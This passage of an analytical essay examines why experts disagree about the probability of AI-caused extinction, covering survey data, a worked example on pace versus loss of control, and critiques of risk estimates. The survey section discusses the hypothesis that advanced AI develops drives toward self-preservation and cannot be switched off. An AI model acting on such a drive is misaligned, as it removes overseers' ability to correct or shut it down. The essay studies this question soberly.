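Even one expert's estimate can differ between sources. Snoswell and colleagues report that Geoffrey Hinton gives a 10–20% chance that AI will lead to human extinction within three decades. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which takes its figures from a campaign website's list, gives about 50% for him. The second figure has no deadline, so the two may be consistent, but each alone gives a very different impression of his view. The same list runs from 0% for Yann LeCun to almost 100% for the safety writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy. That gap is far too wide to be explained by differences in definitions.

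*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, reaches a similar conclusion about definitions. It states that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. Language models drafted most of the report, and RAND's researchers checked it.

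Experts may also disagree about risk because they expect AI to advance at different speeds, and faster progress leaves less time to make it safe. At the summit, attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give a higher risk, but the correlation was weak (−0.25, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect one). Squaring it gives about 0.06, so differences in timing account for only about 6% of the variation in the attendees' risk estimates. Pace may matter more among experts generally, since 73% of the attendees gave AGI at least an even chance by 2035, and such limited disagreement about timing can weaken the correlation.

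Views on control can produce much larger differences than views on pace. Suppose one researcher thinks superintelligence has a 90% chance of arriving this century and another thinks the chance is 45%. If they agree about everything else, the first researcher's estimate of disaster is only twice as high. But suppose the first also thinks there is a 30% chance that people would permanently lose control of such a system, while the second thinks there is a 1% chance. Their estimates of disaster are then 27% (0.9 × 0.3) and 0.45% (0.45 × 0.01). The first is 60 times the second, with a factor of 2 coming from their disagreement about pace and a factor of 30 from their disagreement about control.

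The numbers are invented, but the pattern fits the dispute between LeCun and Evan Hubinger over control. It also fits the 2022 forecasting tournament, where the most and least worried participants differed mainly about the distant future.

### Whether sceptics know the arguments

Field ran his 2025 survey to find out why experts disagree so much about the danger. He emailed 1,090 people. Most had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and the others included about 100 PhD students, about 20 of his LinkedIn connections and a group of AI safety researchers from a fellowship programme in Cambridge. He received 111 responses, or about 10%.

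Field asked respondents how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. The respondents then rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), read a short passage about AI, and rated the statements again. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, which is close to the machine Good described. The table shows five of the statements, with the share who agreed and the average rating in each group before they read the passage.

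| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
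| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Quoting the 77% as a consensus leaves out the 43% who thought the risks were overstated. The two shares add up to 120%, so if the same people rated both statements, at least 20% agreed with both. The two views are compatible, just as an engineer can think that newspapers exaggerate the danger of a bridge collapse and still want other engineers to inspect the bridge.

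Safety researchers differ from both other groups on every row, but there were very few of them. Their averages are all consistent with a group of seven (1.86, for example, is 13 divided by 7), so replacing two or three respondents could have changed the figures a lot.

Field sees two worldviews in the answers. People who regard AI as a "controllable tool" tend to think that the risks are overstated, that future systems will have no goals of their own, and that someone can always switch them off. People who regard it as an "uncontrollable agent" expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. But many of the links between these beliefs may be weak, since he included correlations as low as 0.25, so plenty of respondents probably held some views from each side. Those who wanted AGI soon gave the statement about switching AI off an average of 3.4, barely above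 neutral.

His main explanation is that many sceptics don't know the arguments. One term he asked about was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. Only 21% of respondents knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. (The abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which doesn't match these results.) He also asked about "scalable oversight", or ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Among those who knew that term, 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

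That apparently large effect is based on a small group, because only 23% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence". If all 111 answered, that is about 25 people, and 15% of them is about four. The correlation between knowing the term and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief.

It is also unclear whether learning the arguments makes people worry or whether people who already worry go and learn them. 51% of respondents expected drives towards self-preservation to emerge, so some may know the idea without knowing its technical name. The safety researchers, in turn, were less familiar with some of the harder machine learning terms, so a sceptic could reply that the worried people don't understand how the systems work.

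The reading passages offered a better test, because Field assigned them at random. Some people read a warning by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy or Leopold Aschenbrenner, and others read a WIRED article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism, the warnings should have raised concern more than the article did, but Field found no clear difference. However, only 87 people continued past the reading, and five minutes with an excerpt teaches someone little about a field.

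Results from the Harvard event were also mixed. Before the talk, people who knew more about the subject did not give significantly different estimates from people who knew less. Afterwards, 9 of the 15 who had known only a little raised their estimates, but none of the 10 self-described experts did. Hearing the case for danger can evidently raise newcomers' estimates, at least for an evening and among people who chose to attend. It is less likely to explain why informed people disagree, since few participants in the 2022 tournament changed their minds.

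### Whether the probabilities are any use

Some critics doubt that anyone should use these estimates at all. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a government needs reasons it can explain to the public before it restricts people's freedom, and that a probability of extinction from AI doesn't provide those reasons. They consider three ways to justify such a probability.

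The first is past experience. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. Extinction from AI has no such class. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as substitutes, but neither helps much in predicting whether people will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

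The second is a tested theory. Scientists can estimate the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity, even though it has never happened, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to work out how often large ones occur. AI risk depends on inventions and political decisions, and nobody has a comparable model of those.

The third is a forecaster's record, since someone who has often been right may deserve trust even without fully explaining a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at ordinary questions may not carry over to such an unusual event, and that you can't tell from a good record whether someone overestimates very small risks.

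They show this with two imaginary forecasters. One always gives the true probability of an event. The other does too, except that she never goes below 1%, so she says 1% even when the truth is one in a million. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only about one event in a hundred, and by at most one percentage point. With the logarithmic score, a common scoring method, the number of forecasts needed to tell them apart grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the lowest probability she will give. For ε = 0.01, that is about 100 million forecasts. With the Brier score, it grows as 1/ε⁶, or about a trillion forecasts for the same ε.

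The example is persuasive about tiny risks. It applies less to the dispute between people who answer 5% and people who answer 50%, because ordinary scoring can detect errors of that size given enough similar events. Extinction has no similar events to score, so the lack of a reference class is the more important objection.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think the estimates are probably too high, because of who goes into AI research, safety work and forecasting. They say forecasters might also underestimate the risk for other reasons, but they don't discuss those reasons because they think the burden of proof lies with anyone who wants to restrict AI. That is a reasonable view about politics, but it doesn't show that the risk is lower than estimated.

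They wrote that anyone who did use the tournament's figures should prefer the superforecasters', but the superforecasters have so far been no more accurate than the experts.

Molly Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, disagrees with their conclusion. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) defends putting probabilities on rare and distant events and thinks they can help with policy. A forum's automatic summary of the piece lists two of her reasons, that numbers make it possible to hold forecasters to account and that they work well alongside scenario planning. Accountability is a strong reason for forecasts of AI progress, which people can check within a few years, but a weak one for forecasts of extinction.

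A stronger reply is that governments have to decide something, and any decision depends on at least a rough estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, partly because they think restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader objected under their essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would make it worse.

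RAND's report takes a position between the two sides. Defence planners prepare for an attack without agreeing on its probability, as long as it is plausible and would do great harm. Governments could prepare for rapid AI progress in the same way. Planners still need a rough idea of what is plausible, or they would have to prepare for every imaginable threat, but they don't need to know whether the probability is 3% or 5%. *The Economics of p(doom)* similarly uses several scenarios to study how much a society should pay to remove the risk, without predicting which is right.

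How precise the risk estimate has to be depends on the policy's drawbacks. If a precaution with small drawbacks were justified for removing any risk above 0.1%, the tournament's experts (3%) and superforecasters (0.38%) should both support it, despite their different estimates. If a policy with larger drawbacks were justified only above 1%, the experts should support it and the superforecasters should not. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies of the first kind, which would help even if the risk were negligible. A ban on superintelligence could have far larger drawbacks, so both its supporters and its opponents have to rely on the estimates that experts agree about least.
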